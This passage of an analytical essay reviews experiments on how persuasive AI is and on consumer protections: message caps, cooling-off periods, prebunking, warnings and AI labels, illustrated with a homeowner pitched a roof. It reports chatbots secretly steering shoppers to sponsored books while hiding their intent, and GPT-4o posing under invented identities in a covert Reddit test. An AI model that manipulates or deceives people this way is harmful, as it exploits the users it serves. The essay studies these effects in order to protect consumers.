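where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned data already collected. Suppose the debaters averaged 54 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point. Its new target is (54 − 30)/0.5 = 48 words, which brings the final average back to 54. The cap therefore held on average and not for each message. A legal limit would need software outside the model that cuts off or holds back messages.

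A persuader could also get round such a limit by talking for longer. The experiment prevented this by ending every conversation after at most ten exchanges. At the capped rate of about two claims per exchange, an AI would need about 20 exchanges to make 37 claims, and the other person would spend half an hour waiting for its replies. Someone worried about her roof might well stay that long, or come back the next day. An effective rule would probably have to limit total sales talk as well as the size of each message.

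The cap would be a considerable burden on everyone else, because people who ask for a long explanation of roof underlay quickly have good reason to want one. Applying the cap only to sales or campaigning would spare most of them, but the regulator would then have to decide when a general-purpose assistant is selling, which is one of the judgements that structural rules are supposed to avoid.

### From attitudes to actions

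The researchers tested the cap only on attitudes, while most rules that protect buyers apply to acts. AI can influence acts too. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After chatting with the AI or a canvasser, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who spoke to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who spoke to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors gave larger amounts.

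Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. The objection is fair, especially as participants were giving away money they had only just received. The charity's earlier donors had given AppcoUK an average of about £36 each, and the experiment gave canvassers who are skilled at securing donations of that size no chance to use that skill.

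Signing a petition also takes little effort, but it is a real action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems encourage people to sign genuine petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

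The same experiments give a reason to doubt that capping the AI's speed and length would do much to limit its effect on people's actions. The researchers compared how much each version of the AI changed support for a petition with how much it changed signing. They found no significant correlation, either across 15 combinations of model and instructions (r = 0.05) or across eight persuasion strategies (r = 0.18). Samples this small are weak evidence that no relationship exists, since with 15 data points and a measured correlation of 0.05, the true value could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

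Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI could easily ask "Will you do it today?" within a 50-word limit. If the limit works by reducing information, it may not reduce this kind of influence much, but nobody has tested the limit on donations, signatures or purchases.

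AI changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition, but it mostly got signatures from people who did. This affects what a delay can achieve. A supporter who signs because someone finally asked her may feel no regret two weeks later, and a deferred opt-in would mainly exclude supporters who forget to confirm. The homeowner, who had no plans to buy a roof, is more like the people whose attitudes changed.

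### A shopping assistant with a sponsor

Purchases give a more direct test, although the available experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, used e-books. Customers choosing at random would have picked a secretly sponsored book 20% of the time. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of customers chose one. With a chatbot that also put them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more than with search. When the experimenters told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

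The instruction to persuade therefore did far more than the chat format. This suggests forbidding shops to give an assistant a sales objective, a structural rule that would act earlier than any waiting period. The results suggest that if shops obeyed, the share of customers choosing a sponsored book would fall from about 61% to about 27%, without customers having to notice anything. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives in this way and having independent auditors inspect the hidden instructions. Enforcement would depend on those audits, since customers can't see what a company has told its chatbot. When the experimenters told the chatbot to hide its intent as well as persuade, 40.7% of customers still chose a sponsored title.

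The chatbot did much of its steering by underselling the alternatives. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and was much more likely to attach warnings or reservations to unsponsored books. Those reservations, and flat descriptions of unsponsored books, were most strongly linked to customers' choices, but the models chose their own tactics, so these links may not be causal. A word limit would still allow this steering, because a chatbot with only 50 words could use 40 of them on the sponsored book.

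The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average and were close substitutes, so the experiment shows how easily AI can steer people between cheap, similar products. It is much weaker evidence that AI could make someone want an $18,000 roof.

### Whether people notice false claims

Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly could not recognise false claims, so more information may not make people harder to mislead. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A seller who optimises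 a chatbot for sales may therefore unintentionally cause it to make more false statements.

People are harder to mislead when they have some way of knowing the answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers and human persuaders could earn money by doing well. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers followed Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4% of the time, so they avoided the mistake more often than not. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was about as persuasive as humans overall but better at misleading people.

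Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly one point with each question, while humans stayed equally persuasive. Quiz takers who remained confident of the right answer when Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%), and they seem to have learned that it was unreliable. The homeowner has less chance to learn this way because she may not find out for years whether the agent was right about her roof.

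People may also resist AI less because they see no point in arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed. If this holds more widely, contests that conceal the partner's identity may understate how much an AI can persuade people who know what it is.

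### How much of the effect remains

The best long-term evidence comes from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their experiments. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans, and the share of its effect that remained was at least as large as theirs.

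About four and a half months later, participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The result suggests that a single chat does not create a lasting habit of giving. It does not show that donors regretted their first gift, because nobody offered them the money back. A right to cancel depends on people wanting to undo an earlier decision, and they may not want to even if they would not make the same decision again.

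The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on political attitudes remained after one month. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which offers a rough comparison at two months, tested personalised AI conversations against a textbook passage for correcting false beliefs. The conversations worked better at first. Their advantage had shrunk two months later, but both groups still did better than a neutral control group. Corrections of conspiracy beliefs seem more durable. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced such beliefs by 20%, and the effect persisted two months later.

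Most legal cooling-off periods, such as three business days in the United States and 14 days in Europe, end well before any of these dates. Two studies measured effects at about two weeks, and neither found that they had faded.

In the first, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a harsher or more lenient view of some of them. Among the 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days, the average rating of the misdeeds it had defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chat, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. This suggests that the effect lasted but does not show that it grew, because the further drop of 0.17 points was not significant and ratings in the control condition fell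 by the same amount over those two weeks.

The second study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), had 400 participants. It reports that a conversation with AI raised their intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong, by the same amount immediately and after 14 days. But given the margin of error, almost half the effect could have been lost by then. It is also unclear how far a result about humility applies to a specific belief, such as that one's roof is about to fail.

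None of these studies measured anything between the first day and day 14, so one can only estimate the effect in the period that matters most for a short wait. If 39% of the effect remains after 30 days and it shrinks by the same proportion each day, 91% remains on day three and 64% on day 14. But that would leave almost nothing after ten months, when the experiments found 14%. A curve that falls quickly and then flattens, with a share of (1 + t)^−0.27 remaining after t days, comes closer. It gives 68% on day three, 48% on day 14 and 21% after ten months.

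Under the earlier model's illustrative assumptions about behaviour, a three-day deferred opt-in would then stop 18 to 39 of every 100 sales to persuaded buyers, and a 14-day one would stop 42 to 57. A right to cancel would undo one to five of them. These are rough guesses because they combine results from different models and political issues. If the two-week studies are a better guide than the curves, even a 14-day wait would do little unless people used it to get new information. But if the effect fades mostly overnight, three days would be nearly as good as 14. An experiment that asked different groups to decide again after one, three, seven and 14 days could settle much of this.

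The persuaders also had no further contact with their targets before these follow-ups, so the figures describe a waiting period in which the seller does not contact the buyer.

### Repeated conversations and long relationships

The quiz experiment suggests that people become harder to persuade as they get to know an AI system, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) suggests the opposite. Over four weeks, a chatbot consistently corrected people's false beliefs, and its influence may have grown. However, when people judged true and false items without help after using the chatbot in the same session, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points from each round of the study to the next.

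The difference may lie in how reliable each system was. The quiz persuaders argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people reason to distrust them. People who have had good advice from an assistant for a year have no such reason, so they might hardly resist its first piece of bad advice. No experiment has tested this directly, partly for ethical reasons, since researchers would have to build up people's trust and then abuse it.

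*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on repeated contact. In this study, 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. They reported how much their opinion had changed after each conversation, but not again just before the next one, so the data do not directly measure how much of each week's effect had faded. The 770 were those who completed every stage, out of 2,644 who registered, and they probably had more patience with chatbots than most people.

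Nearly all measurements of persuasive strength come from studies that paid people to take part in text chats with strangers. Outside such studies, people can ignore a message or close the window. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI had superhuman persuasive power in practice, its effects should be visible by now in politics and elsewhere, and that they are not. Linch similarly places current systems between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing attention. Linch also mentions a covert test on Reddit in which GPT-4o changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. Its accounts used invented identities, including that of a rape victim, a kind of lie not allowed in ethical experiments.

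Long relationships could change these results in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to a friend or a family doctor. Similarly, an assistant that someone consults every day might persuade that person more than any system in these experiments. It could make its case over many conversations instead of in 14 minutes, so a cap on message length would hardly limit it. Measurements of how fast the effect of one conversation fades would also be a poor guide to how long a belief lasts when later conversations renew it.

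## Trials of prebunking and warnings

Most people in the experiments with AI persuaders had no preparation. Psychologists have tried to prepare people for persuasion since the early 1960s, and several teams have recently tested their methods against chatbots. The homeowner might learn rebuttals to the arguments she is likely to hear, the techniques behind them, or only that someone is about to try to persuade her. Methods that require her to recognise less have a better chance against an AI whose techniques nobody has catalogued.

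### From rebuttals to games and videos

The social psychologist William McGuire began with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who have never heard such a belief attacked have no practice in defending it. McGuire gave them a mild attack together with its rebuttal, a method psychologists call inoculation by analogy with vaccination, and then measured how well the belief stood up to a stronger attack.

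The steps come in a fixed order. In the roof example, a consumer group would first warn the homeowner that salespeople may try to convince her that a sound roof is failing. This threat gives her a reason to prepare. The group would then show her a weakened example, such as the claim that one cracked tile means the whole roof is failing. Finally, it would refute the claim by explaining that a roofer can replace a single tile and that damp in the loft is a better sign of trouble. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate study that worked this way. The researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead the public and gave them facts to rebut the misinformation. They found that this partly protected people when they met the misinformation later.

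McGuire also tested whether the rebuttal has to match the later attack. According to *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, a meta-analysis found that people resist equally well when the attack uses arguments that the treatment never mentioned. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which attributes the finding to Banas and Rains (2010), calls this "umbrella protection". This is encouraging, because an AI agent may well come up with arguments that no leaflet covered. But the protection applies to one belief, so a homeowner prepared for arguments about her roof may have no defence against arguments about her boiler. Classic inoculation also assumes that people start with a correct belief, as *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out, but it could protect a mistaken belief just as well.

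Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and their colleagues therefore switched to teaching people about techniques that might appear in misinformation on any subject. In their browser game Bad News, players gather followers by spreading fake news. They impersonate people, stir up emotion, polarise groups, put forward conspiracy theories, discredit opponents and troll. They lose if their credibility runs out. The game takes about 15 minutes and people have played it over a million times, according to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023). A shorter game, Go Viral!, is about COVID-19.

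Videos fit the same steps into less than a minute. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, on scapegoating, taking information out of context and discrediting opponents through personal attacks. Each video opens with an emotional warning, shows small examples of the technique, explains why they mislead and ends with a call to action. The campaign behind them reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections.

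A forewarning announces only that persuasion is coming, sometimes with the topic or the side, and omits the lesson that prebunking includes. It can still prompt people to argue back, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). Wood and Quinn's two meta-analyses of forewarning research (2003) found that warned people generally resisted more after hearing the message. Before hearing it, though, some had already moved towards the persuader's side, mainly on topics they cared little about.

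| Preparation | What the target learns beforehand | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | Weak points in particular arguments | Defend that one belief |
| Technique games and videos | The signs of particular tactics | Spot a tactic when it comes |
| Forewarning | That someone intends to persuade her | Examine or discount what she hears |
| AI label | That an AI wrote the message | Decide whether that matters |

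### How much prebunking helps, and for how long

Researchers usually report these effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If d is 0.2, the average treated person does better than about 58% of untreated people, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

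According to Smith and colleagues, the meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation and forewarning increased resistance to persuasion, with effect sizes of roughly 0.35 to 0.43. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies on misinformation, with 42,530 people in total. Inoculation made misinformation less credible to people (effect size 0.36), but had a smaller effect on their ability to tell reliable from unreliable information (0.20). The difference matters because a treatment can lower belief in misinformation by making people more sceptical of all information.

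In the trial by Biddlestone and colleagues, 19,735 people aged 45 and over watched either a prebunking video or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, then rated a series of posts. The benefits were between 0.08 and 0.38. The 50-second videos on scapegoating and on missing context improved people's ability to rate manipulative posts as more manipulative than honest ones by about 0.1, but the 20-second versions had no significant effect on this ability. The video on missing context also helped people judge the other two techniques. None of the videos made people significantly more suspicious of honest posts.

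These were easy conditions for the videos. People rated the posts immediately after watching, starting with the technique they had just seen, and the survey asked them whether each post was manipulative. Even so, participants on average correctly named the missing-context technique only 36% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The homeowner would have to spot a technique during a conversation, perhaps months later, without being asked to look for one.

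Evidence about how long the protection lasts is thin, because 35 of the 42 studies that Lu and colleagues pooled measured the effect immediately. In experiments with the game Bad News, Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the effect lasted at least three months when they tested people regularly, but had largely gone after two months when they did not. The tests probably acted as boosters. A homeowner who played the game in January and never thought of it again would have little protection left when the agent called in October. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes that people also have to choose to take part in prebunking. Few studies have tried it outside the laboratory.

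### Better judgement or more suspicion

The worry that prebunking only makes people more suspicious comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators. An operator who reports every flicker as an aircraft will miss no aircraft but will raise many false alarms. The theory therefore distinguishes between the ability to tell an aircraft from noise (discrimination) and the general readiness to report one (response bias).

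Consider a reader who judges 100 true and 100 false headlines. Let H be the share of true headlines that she believes and F the share of false ones. Her discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and her response bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means she is better at telling true from false, and a higher c means she is more inclined to call anything false. The figures below are invented.

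| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any treatment | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After a treatment that raises suspicion | 63 | 22 | 141 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| After a treatment that improves judgement | 80 | 22 | 158 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

Both treatments cut belief in false headlines from 40 to 22, so they would look equally good if a researcher measured only that. But the suspicious reader also stopped believing 17 true headlines, so she judges almost the same number of headlines correctly as before.

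Her suspicion can do good or harm, depending on how much of what she reads is true. It lowers her accuracy from 78% to 64.5% if 90% of the headlines are true, but raises it from 62% to 76.5% if 90% are false. Ordinary news is more like the first case, and people are already too sceptical of it. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) analysed news judgements by 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people rejected false stories more reliably than they accepted true ones (d = 0.32). A chat with an agent on commission may be closer to the second case. If so, general suspicion is a reasonable response to the roofing agent, but it would be harmful towards an assistant that usually gives good advice.

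### The dispute over prebunking games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this kind of analysis to five earlier papers on Bad News and Go Viral!. Their measure of discrimination is, roughly, the chance that a true headline gets a higher reliability rating than a false one, so 0.5 means guessing. In one experiment, discrimination among 96 people who played Bad News rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could be due to chance. Their response bias, on a scale from −1 (believing everything) to +1 (believing nothing), rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The largest data set, with 13,564 players, showed a small gain in discrimination, from 0.88 to 0.91. But as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue in a later paper with Tina Seabrooke, its true headlines had received so much news coverage that many players would already have known they were true.

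That paper, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), followed up the study with the best result for the game, an effect on discrimination of 0.45 among 1,002 people in India. Everyone in that study rated the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before playing and one after, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues reversed the order for half of their 150 Indian participants. The effect on discrimination was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, and suspicion did not rise significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

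Researchers suggest several reasons why the game might fail. It teaches players to spot falsehoods but teaches them little about recognising true news. Reputable newspapers also use some of the techniques it covers, such as polarising language. And people already judge headlines fairly well by intuition, which explicit rules may not improve. Adding exercises with feedback seems to help, although the gains so far have been small.

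The main reply from van der Linden's side was *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), in which Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias. Part of the suspicion in earlier studies may also come from their design. The consensus statement suggests that showing people more false items than true ones can make them more sceptical, and the Indian experiments used six false headlines for every two true ones.

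The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the reply impressive but notes that all 33 experiments were the research group's own. If they shared a flaw, such as falsehoods that were unrealistically easy to spot, pooling them would not remove it. An independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024) had found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

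A second signal-detection meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, also supports the critics. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 people, inoculation and media literacy training made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false, while paying them for correct answers did improve their judgement. The evidence against inoculation is weaker than the total suggests, since only 2,711 people received inoculation alone. An extended analysis found that people were better at telling true from false after three to four weeks, though they were still more suspicious.

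The evidence for videos is better than the evidence for games, and a small real improvement in judgement seems more likely than none. But all these trials used headlines or posts that contained familiar tricks. Much of the success of AI persuaders comes from presenting large amounts of relevant-looking information. A long, polite, one-sided case for a new roof needs none of the six techniques in Bad News, so a person who had mastered the game could still find nothing in it to object to.

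### A short warning before talking to AI

A much simpler preparation has done better against AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a few sentences warning that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Warned participants changed their views 48.1% less than unwarned ones (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

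In the first of the two experiments, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in people's views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The 48% figure should be treated with some caution. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, which is about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned participants moved on average. However, the two averages weight the topics differently and the 8.4-point average is very imprecise, so this comparison does not provide an alternative estimate. The warning may also have removed a larger share of the persuasion than these results suggest. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's starting views, and people who give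 an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway, so some of the measured change may not have been persuasion.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, which suggests that it did not make them suspicious of every chatbot. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also made people resist good advice, and contested political questions have no right answers by which to judge how well people tell good advice from bad. The roofing agent with a sound case might lose as much from such a warning as the one with a bad case. Orchinik and Rand also measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

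### Knowing the intent and knowing the tactic

In the second experiment, a third group read the same warning and was also told which side the AI had been instructed to argue. Their views changed 3.5 points less than those of unwarned people, compared with 3.2 points less for people who read only the general warning. The difference between the two warnings was far from significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest extra benefit. The extra information may have been redundant, because people can tell after a reply or two which side an AI is taking on the death penalty. It might help more when it is hard to tell what the AI is promoting, as with a shopping assistant that quietly favours certain brands.

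The result suggests that people can resist persuasion without learning to identify particular tactics. The warning mentioned one tactic, selective emphasis, but almost every persuader uses it, and participants did not have to find an instance of it. The warning is still a recognition-based protection, since it works by telling people about the attempt to persuade them, but new tactics do not make it out of date.

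This finding may help explain the result of the experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which an interface that disclosed manipulative tactics cut belief change by 78%. Before people could use the interface's labels, they saw a compulsory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The experiment tested the notice and the labels together, so the notice may have caused much of the reduction.

The labels would also be hard to provide in practice. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot plan its tactic before each reply and took the labels from that plan, which a real manipulator would not share. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs hardly more than chance. People also made limited use of what they learned. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and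 showed no resistance in about 40%. Their intention to follow its advice fell, but by less than their belief in its good intentions.

Teaching people how AI systems work is another way to convey intent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues had people play the part of a language model going through its training, which included examples of persuasive and manipulative text. Participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video on the history of AI. If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would be. The estimate is imprecise because only 274 people took part. Persuasion fell for the charity request as well as for the request with no stated cause.

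### Why a label does less than a warning

Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves give people less information than these warnings do. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label. On average, the messages moved support by 9.7 points.

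Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how much their views changed. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so any protection is likely to be slight. Earlier results are less uniform. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But the studies reviewed in *Sensed but Not Told* suggest that labels change what people think of a message more readily than what they do in response.

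A label saying that an AI wrote a message does not tell readers what the message is meant to achieve, so it gives them no reason to expect a one-sided case. The words "expert AI model" may even make the message more credible. This could explain why the label failed and the warning worked, but the experiments also differed in other ways. One used a single message and the other a conversation, and no experiment has tested the label and the warning against the same kind of persuader.

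Announcing an intent to persuade does not always work either. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the advance warning and labels had no significant effect on shoppers' choices. The shoppers may have taken the warning for ordinary advertising. They also had less to defend, because few people have a view about which of several unfamiliar novels to read, whereas they usually have some view on immigration or taxes before a chatbot brings it up. If the second explanation is right, a warning would help the homeowner more if she already believed her roof was sound than if she had never thought about it.

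### Help that does not become a skill

People are poor at spotting manipulation, so a friendly AI could do it for them, but they may then not learn to manage alone. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, discussing with a chatbot whether a news item was real or fake raised the 67 participants' accuracy by 21% on average. By week four, however, their accuracy on new items after the chatbot was removed was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at detecting fakes. Their accuracy on items they judged before the chatbot helped did not improve significantly either.

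The sample is small, and the items were headlines paired with images, some of them AI-generated, which are very different from a sales talk. Still, the results do not support the hope that people would gradually learn to recognise manipulation from a tool that labels it. An AI adviser would have to be present at each important decision, and the homeowner would then depend on its honesty.

### A persuader that is hidden, trusted or ready for the warning

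A persuader who wants to stay hidden will not display a warning. A law can oblige a roofing company to put a notice above its chat window, but it will do little about an agent posing as a neighbour in an online forum. Regulators could instead require a general warning on every chatbot. That would reach more people, but most of them would be asking about recipes or homework, and Smith and colleagues cite evidence that people stop noticing repeated warnings. Even an honest notice may be incomplete. *Sensed but Not Told* studies a chatbot that adapts its persuasion to users' bodily signals, and points out that a disclosure may reveal the sensing without revealing when or how it shaped a particular reply.

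Warnings may also be less effective when people already trust the AI. People who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, which is one reason Orchinik and Rand expected their warning to work, but their participants had only just met the chatbot. A homeowner who has had a year of good advice from an assistant may reasonably decide that the warning is about other systems. Research on human advisers suggests that disclosure can also backfire. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people whose adviser disclosed a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing seemed like accusing the adviser of bias. It is not known whether people would feel the same awkwardness towards an AI companion.

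A capable persuader could also answer the warning. The roofing agent might say that the homeowner is right to be careful, admit two small weaknesses in its case and invite her to check a figure that is correct. If this seems fair to her, she may trust the agent more than before. Inoculation also works for sellers. The agent can predict that her brother will call the quotation too high and refute a weak version of his argument before he speaks. Fraudsters do something similar when they coach bank customers to ignore the bank's warnings. Orchinik and Rand did not test an AI instructed to counter the warning, which would be the most informative next experiment.

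Even if a warning always halved the effect of a pitch, more persuasive agents would offset the benefit. In the earlier model, halving the effect would stop half of the sales to persuaded buyers without delaying anyone. That is about as many as the 42 to 57 in 100 estimated for a 14-day deferred opt-in. But once an agent is twice as persuasive, a warned buyer is as exposed as an unwarned buyer is now. Combining the warning with forced reflection might preserve more of its value by giving the buyer time to act on her doubts.

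## Experiments on pauses and second decisions

If a homeowner doubts the agent's pitch, a rule can give her a chance to act on her doubts by making her wait, asking her to decide again, or both. In experiments, a day's wait changed only a minority of choices. The default and whether people were asked to decide again had much larger effects.

### A right to cancel against an opt-in

In 2016 Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University ran an online experiment for the Consumer Action Law Centre, an Australian consumer group, comparing a right to cancel with a deferred opt-in. WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report on unsolicited selling, describes the design. The researchers offered 759 people a choice between $2 and a gamble that gave them $1 plus a chance to win $25. They randomly assigned the 240 people who took the gamble to four groups of 60.

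The control group received the gamble. A second group had 48 hours to switch to the $2. People in the other two groups got the gamble only if they confirmed it by email within 48 hours. Otherwise they got the $2. The researchers wrote to one of these two groups to ask for confirmation, but not to the other.

| Group | Result of staying silent | People who switched or confirmed | People who ended up with the gamble |
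|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Gamble | No second decision | 60 |
| Right to cancel | Gamble | 0 | 60 |
| Opt-in, with an email asking for confirmation | $2 | 18 | 18 |
| Opt-in, unprompted | $2 | 0 | 0 |

All 240 people had made the same choice, but depending on the default, either everyone in a group or no one could end up with the gamble. The 18 people (30%) who replied probably did so to keep the gamble, since they would have received the $2 without replying, and WEstjustice also describes 30% as the rate of confirmation. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) instead says these people switched to the $2 when asked.

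People probably responded only when contacted because the email reminded them and gave them something to reply to. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, attributes the results to people's reluctance to revisit a decision. The unprompted group's results also show how an opt-in can lose purchases that people want. If the two opt-in groups were alike, roughly 30% of the unprompted group still wanted the gamble enough to answer an email about it, but all of them lost it. The roughly 70% who did not reply to the email may have lost interest, missed it or decided that so little money was not worth a reply.

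The roof-sale model assumed that 90% of willing buyers would confirm. If only 30% did, a deferred opt-in would be better than a right to cancel only when there were fewer than about 1.2 willing buyers for each persuaded one, rather than 5.8. People would probably take more trouble over a roof than over a dollar or two. WEstjustice makes the same point about small stakes and proposes a limited trial with door-to-door sales of solar panels.

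The absence of cancellations is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had pressed these people to take the gamble, so perhaps none of them regretted it. With only 60 people in the group, the true cancellation rate could also be as high as 6%. The experiment shows that people don't bother to revisit a small decision they are content with, but not how many buyers would cancel an $18,000 contract they came to regret.

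### Ownership, the status quo and consistency

Harrison proposes three psychological causes. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. Status quo bias is a preference for keeping things as they are, because people judge any change against the present and feel it as a loss. According to consistency theory, people are uncomfortable contradicting their earlier decisions, and Harrison adds that they are more attached to a choice when they have put effort into it. After signing, the homeowner may begin to think of the new roof as hers, feel that cancelling means losing it, and dislike admitting that she was wrong to sign.

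The experiment did not test these causes separately, but the unprompted opt-in group provides a clue. Its members had chosen the gamble, so a wish to be consistent should have encouraged them to confirm it, yet none did. That wish was evidently too weak to get anyone to write an email, whereas status quo bias and forgetfulness both fit the result.

WEstjustice argues that an opt-in removes the pressure to be consistent, because the buyer has not yet decided anything. That is true if the homeowner receives only a quotation that evening. Under Harrison's proposal, however, she signs an agreement that evening and confirms it 24 to 48 hours later, so she has an earlier decision to be consistent with. The agent could add to the pressure by asking exactly when she will confirm. Questions like that were among the most effective ways of getting signatures in the petition experiments.

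Harrison would also forbid the seller to contact the buyer during the wait. This would protect her from a second pitch, but it would remove the prompt that produced every confirmation in the experiment. A regulator or her bank could instead send a short message asking whether she still wants the contract, and treat silence as no. This might keep the reminder without the sales talk.

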